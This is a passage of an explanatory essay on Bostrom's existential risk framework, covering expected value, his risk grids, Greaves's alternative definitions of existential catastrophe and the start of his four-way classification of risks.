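# Bostrom's existential risk framework and its use in comparing policies

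## Background: the problem Bostrom set out to solve

An existential risk is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) treated these risks as a separate category, and he then argued that anyone acting impartially should usually give priority to reducing them. His framework consists of the definition, a classification of these risks, and a moral argument for that priority based on how much is at stake.

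Bostrom's framework addresses how to compare ways of spending limited resources to reduce very different risks. For example, a donor with a fixed budget might care about humanity as a whole, without favoring her own country or generation. She could fund better bank supervision to make a recession less likely, disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles against the next pandemic, or research on the few events that could cause human extinction. Recessions happen about once a decade and put many people out of work, though most of the jobs return. Severe pandemics are rarer, but the deaths they cause cannot be reversed. Human extinction has never happened and may not happen for a very long time.

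In a note to his 2002 paper, Bostrom also remarked that a million dollars could then make a vast difference to the amount of research on existential risks, while the same sum spent on furthering world peace would have a negligible effect. The contrast reflects how little anyone was spending on existential risk research. It doesn't show how much good the research would do, which a donor needs a common scale to judge.

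### Three papers

Bostrom built the framework in three steps over roughly a decade. The 2002 paper, first written in 2001, appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom measured the size of a risk along three dimensions, which were scope (how many people it threatens), intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and probability. Existential risks are extreme in both scope and intensity. He defined them slightly differently from the definition above, as risks whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most of the paper surveys candidates, from nuclear war and engineered viruses to a badly programmed superintelligence, and groups them under four headings. It ends with a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

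Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, added a comparison between the loss from settling space late and the loss from never settling it. Each year before humanity spreads beyond Earth, energy and matter that could have supported enormous numbers of good lives go to waste. Bostrom argued that someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible should focus on reducing the risk of never settling space, even though this waste seems to be an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and be about equally good in each of them. Starting one year late would lose a billionth of its value. Raising the probability that it happens at all by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of its value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that each percentage point was worth a delay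 of "over 10 million years". This calculation assumes that a delay only removes years from the start of the future. If a delay also changes the probability of settling space, that effect should be counted as a change in risk.

Bostrom used the title phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of delay, but later writers typically use it for the loss that extinction or a flawed future would bring, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

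Most later discussion takes the third text, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013, in the journal *Global Policy*), as the statement of the view. The paper clarified the concept, revised the 2002 classification, and explained at greater length how the case for priority depends on theories of value. It also used existential risk to rethink the ideal of sustainability. A version had been circulating since at least December 2011, when the LessWrong post *Bostrom, “Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity”* linked to it under that title and described it as a substantial rewrite of an earlier draft called "The Concept of Existential Risk".

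### Expected value

All three papers compare actions by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. The first is certain to save 500 lives. The second lowers the probability of an epidemic that would kill a million people from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. This reduces the expected number of deaths from 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 to 0.019 × 1,000,000 = 19,000. The second programme therefore saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and on this measure it is twice as good as the first.

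The programme is also very unlikely to save anybody. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the epidemic either would not have come anyway or will come despite the programme. Many people are somewhat inclined to prefer saving 500 people for certain, and this preference gets stronger as the probabilities shrink and the stakes grow. Existential risk involves much smaller probabilities and much larger stakes.

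For each of her three options, the donor needs to know the probability of each outcome with and without her money, and the value of each outcome. She can get decent figures for the probabilities and values of recessions, but for extinction both are hard to get, for different reasons.

### Probability without a track record

Economists can count past recessions, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so the probability of extinction can't be a frequency in any straightforward way. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief, or credence, that a reasonable person would have on the evidence now available.

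Bostrom's 2013 paper uses the example of a cave that may hold a lion. Someone outside who can't tell takes a risk by going in, even if the cave is empty, and whether she should go in depends on what she has reason to believe. In the same spirit, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent would be misguided, calling this his "subjective opinion". He added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at 1 per cent. In other fields, one could test such estimates by asking people to bet on them, but Bostrom pointed out that this fails for extinction because no one would be alive to collect.

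Bostrom's historical example is the first atomic test, in July 1945. Some of the bomb's builders had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time.

Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, gives details that affect how well the example works. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project. A fission bomb would be hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, and the fear was that fusion would spread uncontrollably through the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. According to an account the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton decided that work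 should continue only if the calculated chance of this was below three in a million. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory group, rejected that account. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he said. He recalled that he had disbelieved the idea from the first minute and had found unjustified assumptions in the calculation that raised the alarm.

Bethe and Bostrom do not really contradict each other here, because Bethe is talking about nitrogen nuclei and Bostrom about what people were in a position to know. But what people are in a position to know can change fast. When Oppenheimer set off for Michigan, a reasonable person without Bethe's command of the physics should have been worried. By the day of the test, after the theorists had worked on the problem, she should have thought disaster very unlikely, with the remaining risk being mostly that the theorists had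 made a mistake. Bostrom's example is therefore stronger for the early months of the project than for the detonation, where he places it.

Some chance of error remained. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reassuring calculation in a report that the Nuclear Secrecy blog's *Document list* dates to 16 August 1946, more than a year after the test. According to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they found that the heated air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions supplied. They concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", which is more guarded than Bethe's "impossible".

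### What counts as a loss

If the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been three in a million, Compton's supposed threshold, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 would have been about 7,000. That is terrible, but small next to the war's daily death toll. If the lives that later generations would have lived also count, the expected loss is larger by whatever factor one thinks the future is larger than the present. The two calculations use the same physics and the same probability, but differ in what they count as a loss.

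Outcomes have to be evaluated before serious risks can be identified, because a risk is a chance of something bad, and measurement alone can't settle what is bad or how bad it is. Even the claim that extinction is bad rests on a value judgement. Bostrom conceded that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, then human extinction should not count as a disaster, and he listed the opposite view among his implicit assumptions. He also noted that if a future is desirable largely because people alive today get to share in it, then even a smooth transition to a flourishing advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would be dead before it arrived. In the 2002 paper, he declined to resolve whether a future's value depends on present people sharing in it.

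Totalism, one of two kinds of evaluation that recur throughout the debate, holds that an outcome is better the larger its sum of wellbeing over all past, present and future lives. A good life that begins in a thousand years therefore adds as much to the sum as an equally good life today.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so bringing additional happy people into existence is not a reason in favour of an action.

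In 2003, Bostrom showed how much depends on the choice between the person-affecting and totalist views. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, then on the person-affecting view sudden extinction is bad because it cuts an average of perhaps 40 years from the life of each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, a total of 240 billion years. Bostrom called this a large disaster but placed it in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, so a donor with this view would have to work out case by case where her money does the most good. On the totalist view, the loss also includes everything that would have come afterwards, and the 240 billion years are a small part of it.

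Bostrom did not think the person-affecting view could include future people on the grounds that most of them will presumably exist whatever we do. Any policy with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so competing policies lead to separate sets of people, and the choice typically makes no particular future person better or worse off. He allowed that his formulation of the view was simple and perhaps not the best available.

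### Why ordinary risk management falls short

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave reasons to think that the methods governments already use to manage risks would fail for extinction. If so, the donor needs a separate framework for extinction, even with agreed probabilities and values.

The first difficulty is that societies cannot learn to prevent existential catastrophes the way they learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents, by suffering them, counting the damage and changing the rules. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so precautions have to be in place before the first one, and people have to make sacrifices for them without ever having seen such a catastrophe. Bostrom added that our institutions, moral norms and fears developed through experience with recurring dangers, and that our collective fear is probably a poor guide to the size of a threat nobody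 has lived through. He thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from rare asteroid or comet impacts.

The point about trial and error is strong, though it does not hold equally for every danger. Bostrom noted that small meteors strike often enough to help us estimate how often a species-destroying one will, but that most of the serious risks have no milder version to learn from. He also observed that the measures that contain limited epidemics, such as monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsed quarantines, would reduce the risk from a pandemic that threatened everyone, and that more spending on them would probably pay for itself even if one ignored extinction. The donor's second and third options may therefore partly fund the same measures.

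The other reason is that safety from extinction is a global public good, which means that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, and so do governments acting alone. Suppose a protective measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with a twentieth of the world's population receives $5 billion of that. If it considers only its own interest, it will not pay, although the world would gain ten times the cost. When a measure is cheap enough, one large country may still find it worth buying alone. American taxpayers, for example, were already funding a NASA programme to track asteroids when Bostrom wrote. This incentive problem is worst for measures that are expensive or that work only if many countries join in.

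Future generations make the shortfall worse because they are most of the beneficiaries if humanity survives for long, yet they can neither vote nor contribute. Bostrom treated their welfare as a further multiplier of the harm, and said that the size of this multiplier depends on whether and how much we discount future benefits. At a constant discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit three hundred years away counts for about one seven-thousandth of the same benefit today, while at a rate of zero it counts in full.

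## The line between catastrophic and existential outcomes

Markets and governments tend to spend too little on preventing worldwide disasters, including recessions, wars and human extinction. But the argument for prioritizing existential risks covers only extinction and outcomes of comparable size, so the donor needs to know which outcomes qualify. Bostrom drew the line between catastrophic and existential outcomes with a grid of risk types in 2002 and redrew it in 2013. Some cases are hard to classify on either grid, mostly disasters from which humanity might or might not recover, and other philosophers have since tried to define the line exactly.

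### The 2002 and 2013 grids

In 2002, Bostrom sorted risks into a grid of six cells by whom they affect directly (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and by whether the victims could recover. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal risk annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a local group, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and the terminal risks are the ones Bostrom calls existential.

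Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent severe brain injury, both of which a person can survive. Humanity could likewise suffer a terminal outcome and go on living, so the category included more than extinction from the beginning.

In 2013, Bostrom used three levels of severity. Imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin people's quality of life, and crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He added two levels of scope above the global one. Trans-generational risks affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational risks affect all or almost all future generations.

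| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

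Bostrom mentioned, but didn't explore, a further level on each axis. A "cosmic" scope would cover disasters that also stop intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the part of the universe we can affect, and a "hellish" severity would cover conditions much worse than death.

Bostrom put a short-lived tyranny in different columns of his 2002 and 2013 grids. In 2002, he listed "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" among the endurable global risks, while the 2013 grid has a short-lived global tyranny under crushing. He did not count such a regime as an existential catastrophe in either paper. In 2002, one axis covered both how badly people suffer and whether humanity recovers. The 2013 grid mostly uses scope for the second question, so a tyranny can be crushing for the people who live under it without being existential, because later generations escape it. This is a clear improvement,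 since under the older grid Bostrom had to call a regime endurable even though millions of people would not survive it.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be extremely horrible, and both it and a ten-year Reich could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. He classed them as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, and he classed a worldwide dark age the same way, provided that it ended. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, ten years of tyranny would take away one hundred-thousandth of that time, and permanent tyranny would take away nearly all of it.

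Whether humanity would recover is a prediction, though, and Bostrom was inconsistent about how certain that prediction has to be. He counted an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, but said that a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, is not one because it wouldn't permanently thwart humanity's potential. Later in the same paper, he wrote that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war are not well known, and that such a war counts as an existential risk if we can't be sure it wouldn't exterminate humankind. By that standard, the smaller war also carries some existential risk unless we can rule out escalation. This problem arises because each cell of the grid describes an outcome, and a single war could have several possible outcomes.

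### The objection that the bar is too high

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's threshold as callous and too high to be a useful measure. World wars, mass enslavement, the Black Death and every genocide in history fall below it. Some of the chapter's arguments are better than others.

One argument for counting genocide as an existential catastrophe is that its perpetrators want to remake the human condition permanently, by eliminating some ways of being human and imposing others. Bostrom's definition includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so genocide would seem to qualify. It would if the perpetrators took over the whole world and kept control of it. When they are defeated, a people and its way of life may still be gone forever, and whether that is a drastic loss for humanity depends on what makes the future valuable.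 A totalist, who values the future by the total welfare it contains, will usually say that it isn't. Someone who thinks much of the future's value lies in the variety of its peoples has a reason to disagree.

The chapter also argues that genocides threaten everyone because they show that nothing in the human condition prevents people from destroying each other. This argument concerns the probability of extinction, so one can accept it without changing which outcomes count as existential. It does suggest that existential risk researchers should read more about genocide. Bostrom had complained that human extinction was neglected because a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, returned fewer than 50 papers on it and 900 on dung beetles. The chapter reports a similar search in March 2020 that found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 7,166 on "genocide". Bostrom's search term had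 therefore missed a large existing literature on how people come to attempt mass destruction.

Another objection is that nobody would be left to verify an existential event. That is true of extinction, but a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery would leave people alive to notice it, though they might not know it was permanent.

The objection is most convincing against Bostrom's wording. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst disasters so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and that they haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The world wars added a great deal to the suffering of the twentieth century. The remark is defensible only if the total includes an enormous future, and whether that future should count so heavily is itself disputed. *Endgame Philosophy*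 also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

Bostrom does not deny this, since he lists the annihilation of several Native American nations as a terminal outcome for those nations. The practical worry is that a donor who looks only at the existential cell will ignore every loss outside it, even though Bostrom drew the boundary to mark the size of a loss.

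### The wider category of global catastrophic risk

Many researchers use the wider category of global catastrophic risk instead of existential risk. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the EA Forum, warns against treating the two terms as equivalent. According to the post, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used the wider term loosely for risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". This definition doesn't depend on whether humanity recovers, so a world war, a ten-year global tyranny and a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would all qualify, even if they left little trace in the statistics three centuries later.

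This makes the wider category easier to apply. To decide whether a pandemic belongs in it, an analyst has to estimate deaths and economic damage over a few years or decades, and doesn't have to predict whether civilisation would recover over the following thousand years. But the category also contains disasters whose long-run effects differ enormously. Bostrom worried in 2013 that new money for existential risk research would mainly go to global catastrophic risks that involve little or no existential risk, because established disciplines could study those with familiar methods.

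An existential catastrophe need not be a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's sense. Suppose humanity stayed at roughly today's level of technology and comfort until the Earth became uninhabitable. No generation would suffer serious damage compared with the one before it, so there would be no global catastrophe. Bostrom would still count this as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have missed almost everything it could have achieved. Grouping this outcome with nuclear war seems strange to people who care mostly about harm, and it shows how much Bostrom's framework depends on the word "potential".

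### Extinction as the whole definition

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared several candidate definitions, beginning with the extinction of the human species. This is wrong in several ways. Humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. If our descendants evolved into another species, that need not be bad. It also wouldn't matter if everyone left Earth for equally good settlements elsewhere, but the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our loss. Greaves therefore arrives at the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

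Greaves adds the word "sentient" to Bostrom's terms. If machines without conscious experience replaced us and went on inventing things, she would count that as extinction. Bostrom would have to count the loss under the second half of his definition, because intelligent life from Earth would continue.

This definition has the advantage that everyone can understand it. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means, since "existential risk" is jargon. Greaves somewhat sympathizes with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for outcomes in which people continue to exist, but keeps the term because the field already uses it.

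The extinction definition has the disadvantage that it misclassifies some losses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everybody dies. The definition counts the eruption as the existential catastrophe, but the regime did most of the damage when it took power, and there was little left to lose by the time of the eruption. Greaves gives the further examples of a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people, without humanity dying out any sooner.

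Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to going beyond extinction in this way. They say the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value and relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. They are right that a definition based on lost value requires somebody to say what is valuable. But a definition based on extinction raises the same problem once someone asks why extinction matters. As Greaves notes, people may doubt that extinction would be enormously bad because they hold a person-affecting view, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because they think humans do more harm than good to other species. Many of these people would still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe. The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it doesn't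 obviously match what most people fear any better.

In 2013, Bostrom counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would treat as relatively benign. He said that badness is not part of the definition, and gave the example of an existential catastrophe that prevents a worse one. Greaves's remaining definitions do depend on how bad an event is, so they would exclude an extinction that was clearly better than the alternative.

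### Loss of value after the fact

Greaves counts events other than extinction as existential catastrophes if they are about as bad as extinction or worse. She assumes for this purpose that extinction would be enormously bad. In the simplest version of her definition, which is applied in hindsight from the end of history, an event is an existential catastrophe if it caused the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

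On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent, it may still fall within a decade, in which case the takeover was not one. People can still act, because the risk depends on present probabilities. If the dictatorship would probably last, preventing it reduces existential risk.

A stranger consequence arises because small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Suppose you help somebody across a road. This slightly changes when she gets home, which eventually changes who is born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent world dictatorship. Your help brought about an enormous loss, so in hindsight it was an existential catastrophe.

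One might reply that helping her cross the road wasn't a catastrophe because nothing bad happened in the event itself. Greaves rejects this reply because it would also exclude standard examples such as a totalitarian takeover, where most of the loss occurs in the centuries that follow. She thinks one could also accept the odd verdict that helping her was a catastrophe, since it has no silly practical implications. Before the event, refusing to help was equally likely to lead to a dictator, so there was never a reason to refuse. For those who don't want to accept the verdict, the natural step is to count only predictable losses, which leads to expected value.

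### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turned a close relative of this into an inequality. Write E(now) for the expected value of the world on present evidence, E(C) for its expected value on the supposition that some event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

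E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

The expected loss from C has to be more than a fraction α of the expected loss from immediate extinction. Greaves suggests that α could be 90 per cent, but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is vague in the same way.

Suppose E(now) is 1,000 units and extinction would leave 100, perhaps because other animals would live on. Humanity's future is then worth 900 units. An event that leaves 400 destroys 600, or two-thirds of that value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if α is 90 per cent. Adding the same amount to 1,000, 100 and 400 doesn't change the fraction lost, so the definition doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

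Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "on the supposition that C happens" means. Greaves shows this with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. They don't know that the rulers' advanced AI makes this impossible. If humanity later discovers the truth (event D), the catastrophe still seems to have happened when the dictatorship took over, and D seems only to inform people about it.

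To see how the definitions differ, suppose people initially put the chance of a permanent regime at 10 per cent. The future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 0, the same as extinction, if it lasts forever. The expected value before the discovery is therefore 90.

Conditioning on D means discarding every possibility in which D doesn't happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If people would almost never find convincing evidence that a regime was permanent when it wasn't, nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to permanent regimes. The expected value therefore drops from 90 to about 0, so D counts as an existential catastrophe.

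Greaves prefers to evaluate D by what it would cause, using an operation called counterfactual imaging. Under imaging, the original 90 to 10 split stays the same, and the value in each case is what it would be if D happened. In the 10 per cent of cases where the regime is permanent, D would be accurate and the future would be worth 0, as before. In the other 90 per cent, D would be misleading evidence, and the regime could still fall. The expected value stays at 90, so D is not a catastrophe. But if the news would make the resistance give up, that would be an effect of D, and imaging would include it.

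Decision theorists know the distinction between evidence and cause from Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both the box and a smaller prize. Someone has already put a fortune in the box if she predicted that you would take only the box. Leaving the smaller prize is evidence that the fortune is there, but doesn't cause it to be there.

Greaves thinks the choice of operation probably doesn't matter for policy in this case. Even if D counts as a catastrophe, people gain nothing by avoiding the discovery, because whatever would stop them from learning that the regime is permanent would also make them less likely to learn that it isn't. The distinction is more useful for checking the definition, which ought to pick out events that cause losses.

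However, imaging doesn't fully support the intuition that the takeover was the catastrophe. Given the evidence available beforehand, supposing that "a dictatorship takes over" means losing about 10 per cent of the future in this example, plus the grim years before its overthrow, while supposing that "a permanent dictatorship takes over" means losing all of it. With α at 50 per cent, whether the episode counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one describes it.

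One solution is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended. The objective chance of escape was already close to zero once the rulers had their technology, whatever the resistance believed. But it is hard to say what these chances are. If physics is deterministic, the physical probability of the actual future was always 1, and no event ever lowers expected value. Greaves therefore considers the chances used in ordinary descriptions of politics and human behaviour, such as John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out war in the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". But biology, psychology and political science may give different chances for the same event, and one would have to choose between them.

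Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which are close to what Bostrom means by "probability", though she doesn't think the argument is decisive. Evidential probabilities also create a problem when an event is already known. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, then supposing in 2023 that it took over doesn't change the probabilities, and the takeover no longer seems to be a catastrophe. The obvious fix is to judge an event by the evidence available before it happened.

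### Potential, escape and existential hope

Bostrom's definition refers to the loss of humanity's potential, not to expected value. The definition in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* also refers to lost potential. Greaves argues that "potential" is either unsuitable for the purpose or another name for expected value.

Potential could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Suppose a world dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential at all. That can't be right, since a 99 per cent chance of permanent tyranny is exactly the kind of thing the concept is for. (Greaves also points out that, strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible, because even after extinction a freak quantum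 fluctuation could put everyone back.)

Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But this definition leaves out the danger of permanent dictatorship, which people worry about because they don't expect humanity to follow the best course. The natural remaining interpretation is that potential falls when probability moves from much better futures to much worse ones, and expected value measures that directly.

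Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the example of a similar dictatorship to make the same point against Bostrom. If there is a slight chance of escape, it seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but it also seems odd to call it one if humanity later recovers, because the loss wasn't permanent. On their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether or not humanity recovers. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

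The two catastrophes are very unequal, which a donor who simply counted existential catastrophes would miss. If the future was originally worth 100 units and the takeover leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value falls from 100 to 1 with the takeover and from 1 to 0 with the loss of hope. Each event destroys at least 99 per cent of the value that existed just before it, but preventing the takeover is worth 99 units and preserving the hope of escape is worth 1.

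If the people do escape, expected value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Their main historical candidate is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past case, and mentions space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

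It is less clear that the concept of existential hope suggests any new actions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish people who try to avert specific threats from people who try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes, and describe the second group as increasing existential hope. Greaves doesn't see the connection to existential hope, because preparing for unknown dangers also reduces existential risk.

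She describes a simple model in which some development S would make the future much better. Suppose the future is worth 100 with S and 10 without it, and extinction is worth 0.

- If S has a 50 per cent chance, the expected value is 55. Learning that S will happen adds 45 and learning that it won't subtracts 45, about 82 per cent of the total in each case. S is a eucatastrophe, and its absence is a catastrophe.
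- If S has a 99 per cent chance, the expected value is 99.1. S adds only 0.9, while its absence costs 89.1, so there is a possible catastrophe and no eucatastrophe.
- If S has a 1 per cent chance, the expected value is 10.9. S adds 89.1, while its absence costs only 0.9, so there is a possible eucatastrophe and no catastrophe.

In all three cases, raising the chance of S by one percentage point is worth 0.9 units. Whether people describe their work as reducing risk or increasing hope depends on what they already expected and does not affect how much good the work does.

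### Why the loss has to be permanent

A definition based only on expected value doesn't require the loss to be permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, this century, creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them for their whole lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss is as large as the loss from extinction, so this would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, and she adds a condition of permanence because the dangers people actually worry about would reduce value across the whole future. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large share of humanity's expected value.

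The permanence condition matters more for some donors than for others. A totalist who expects a long future wouldn't class a thirty-year tyranny as existential even without the condition, because thirty years are a tiny fraction of what she counts. A donor with a person-affecting view might count only the remaining lives of people alive today, which average 40 years. If the tyranny made life worth nothing while it lasted, it would destroy about three-quarters of everything she counts. To her it is about as bad as many extinctions, and only the permanence condition stops it from being classed as existential. So the recovery that made world wars "endurable" for Bostrom matters much less to a donor who doesn't count the lives of the people who recover.

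### A collapse with a good chance of recovery

The definitions also disagree about disasters with uncertain outcomes, which include most of those a government might prepare for. Suppose a war destroys industrial civilisation. There is an 80 per cent chance that humanity will recover completely, and a 20 per cent chance that it never will and that the rest of its future will be worth no more than extinction. If the future without the war is worth 100 and we ignore the immediate deaths, the expected value after the collapse is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the collapse reduces the expected value by 20 per cent.

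With α at 50 per cent, this is not an existential catastrophe when it happens. It still carries a 20 per cent existential risk, which is the chance that humanity will permanently lose all its remaining expected value. If a later event destroyed the remaining chance of recovery, the expected value would fall from 80 to 0, and that event would be the existential catastrophe.

There may be no single event that qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the knowledge and materials needed for recovery slowly disappear, so that the chance of recovery falls by a tenth with each century that passes without it. After fifty centuries, the chance has fallen from 80 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Humanity has lost almost all of its chance of recovery, but the loss in each century was only a tenth of what remained, too little to be an existential catastrophe at α = 50 per cent. The total loss counts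 as one only if we treat the whole five thousand years as a single event.

The after-the-fact definition handles both versions more simply. Under it, the collapse was an existential catastrophe if and only if humanity never recovers, whether the hope of recovery disappeared in a day or over five thousand years. Until the outcome is known, the probability that the collapse was an existential catastrophe is 20 per cent.

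The difference between the definitions matters when adding up probabilities. Suppose one collapse has a 51 per cent chance of recovery and another has a 49 per cent chance. The expected losses are 49 and 51 per cent of the future, so the two are almost equally bad. On the after-the-fact definition, they carry existential risks of 49 and 51 per cent. On the expected value definition with α at 50 per cent, the first collapse is not itself an existential catastrophe but has a 49 per cent chance of leading to one. The second already is an existential catastrophe, so its existential risk is 100 per cent.

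An agency trying to minimise the probability of existential catastrophe would then treat the second collapse as about twice as bad as the first. Expected value is a good way to decide how much a collapse matters, but the after-the-fact definition is better for applying maxipok, which requires a probability to minimise.

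## Bostrom's two classifications of existential risk

Extinction, permanent tyranny and a collapse without recovery could each destroy most of the future's value. They have different causes, so a donor who pays to prevent one may do nothing about the others. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes in 2002 and replaced them with four new ones in 2013. Both schemes sort risks mainly by their outcome for humanity, so a single cause such as nuclear war can appear in more than one class.

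### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 classes depend on whether humanity reaches posthumanity, his term for a society of beings who live much longer and are much more intelligent than people today.

In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, caused by an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. Bostrom ranked his bangs by a rough guess at their probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Someone releases robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves, feed on dirt and eat up the biosphere. He thought such a robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would be a dangerous period in which people could protect themselves only by keeping the technology from anyone who would misuse it.

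In a crunch, people live on but can never become posthuman. A collapse could cause a crunch if earlier generations had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Bostrom judged crunches much less likely than bangs, and thought they would need closer study only if economic and technological development slowed substantially.

In a shriek, humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom's leading scenario begins with an upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. The upload makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to find further improvements, and soon surpasses everyone else. If it then stops others from uploading, the posthuman world may reflect the preferences of one egoistic upload.

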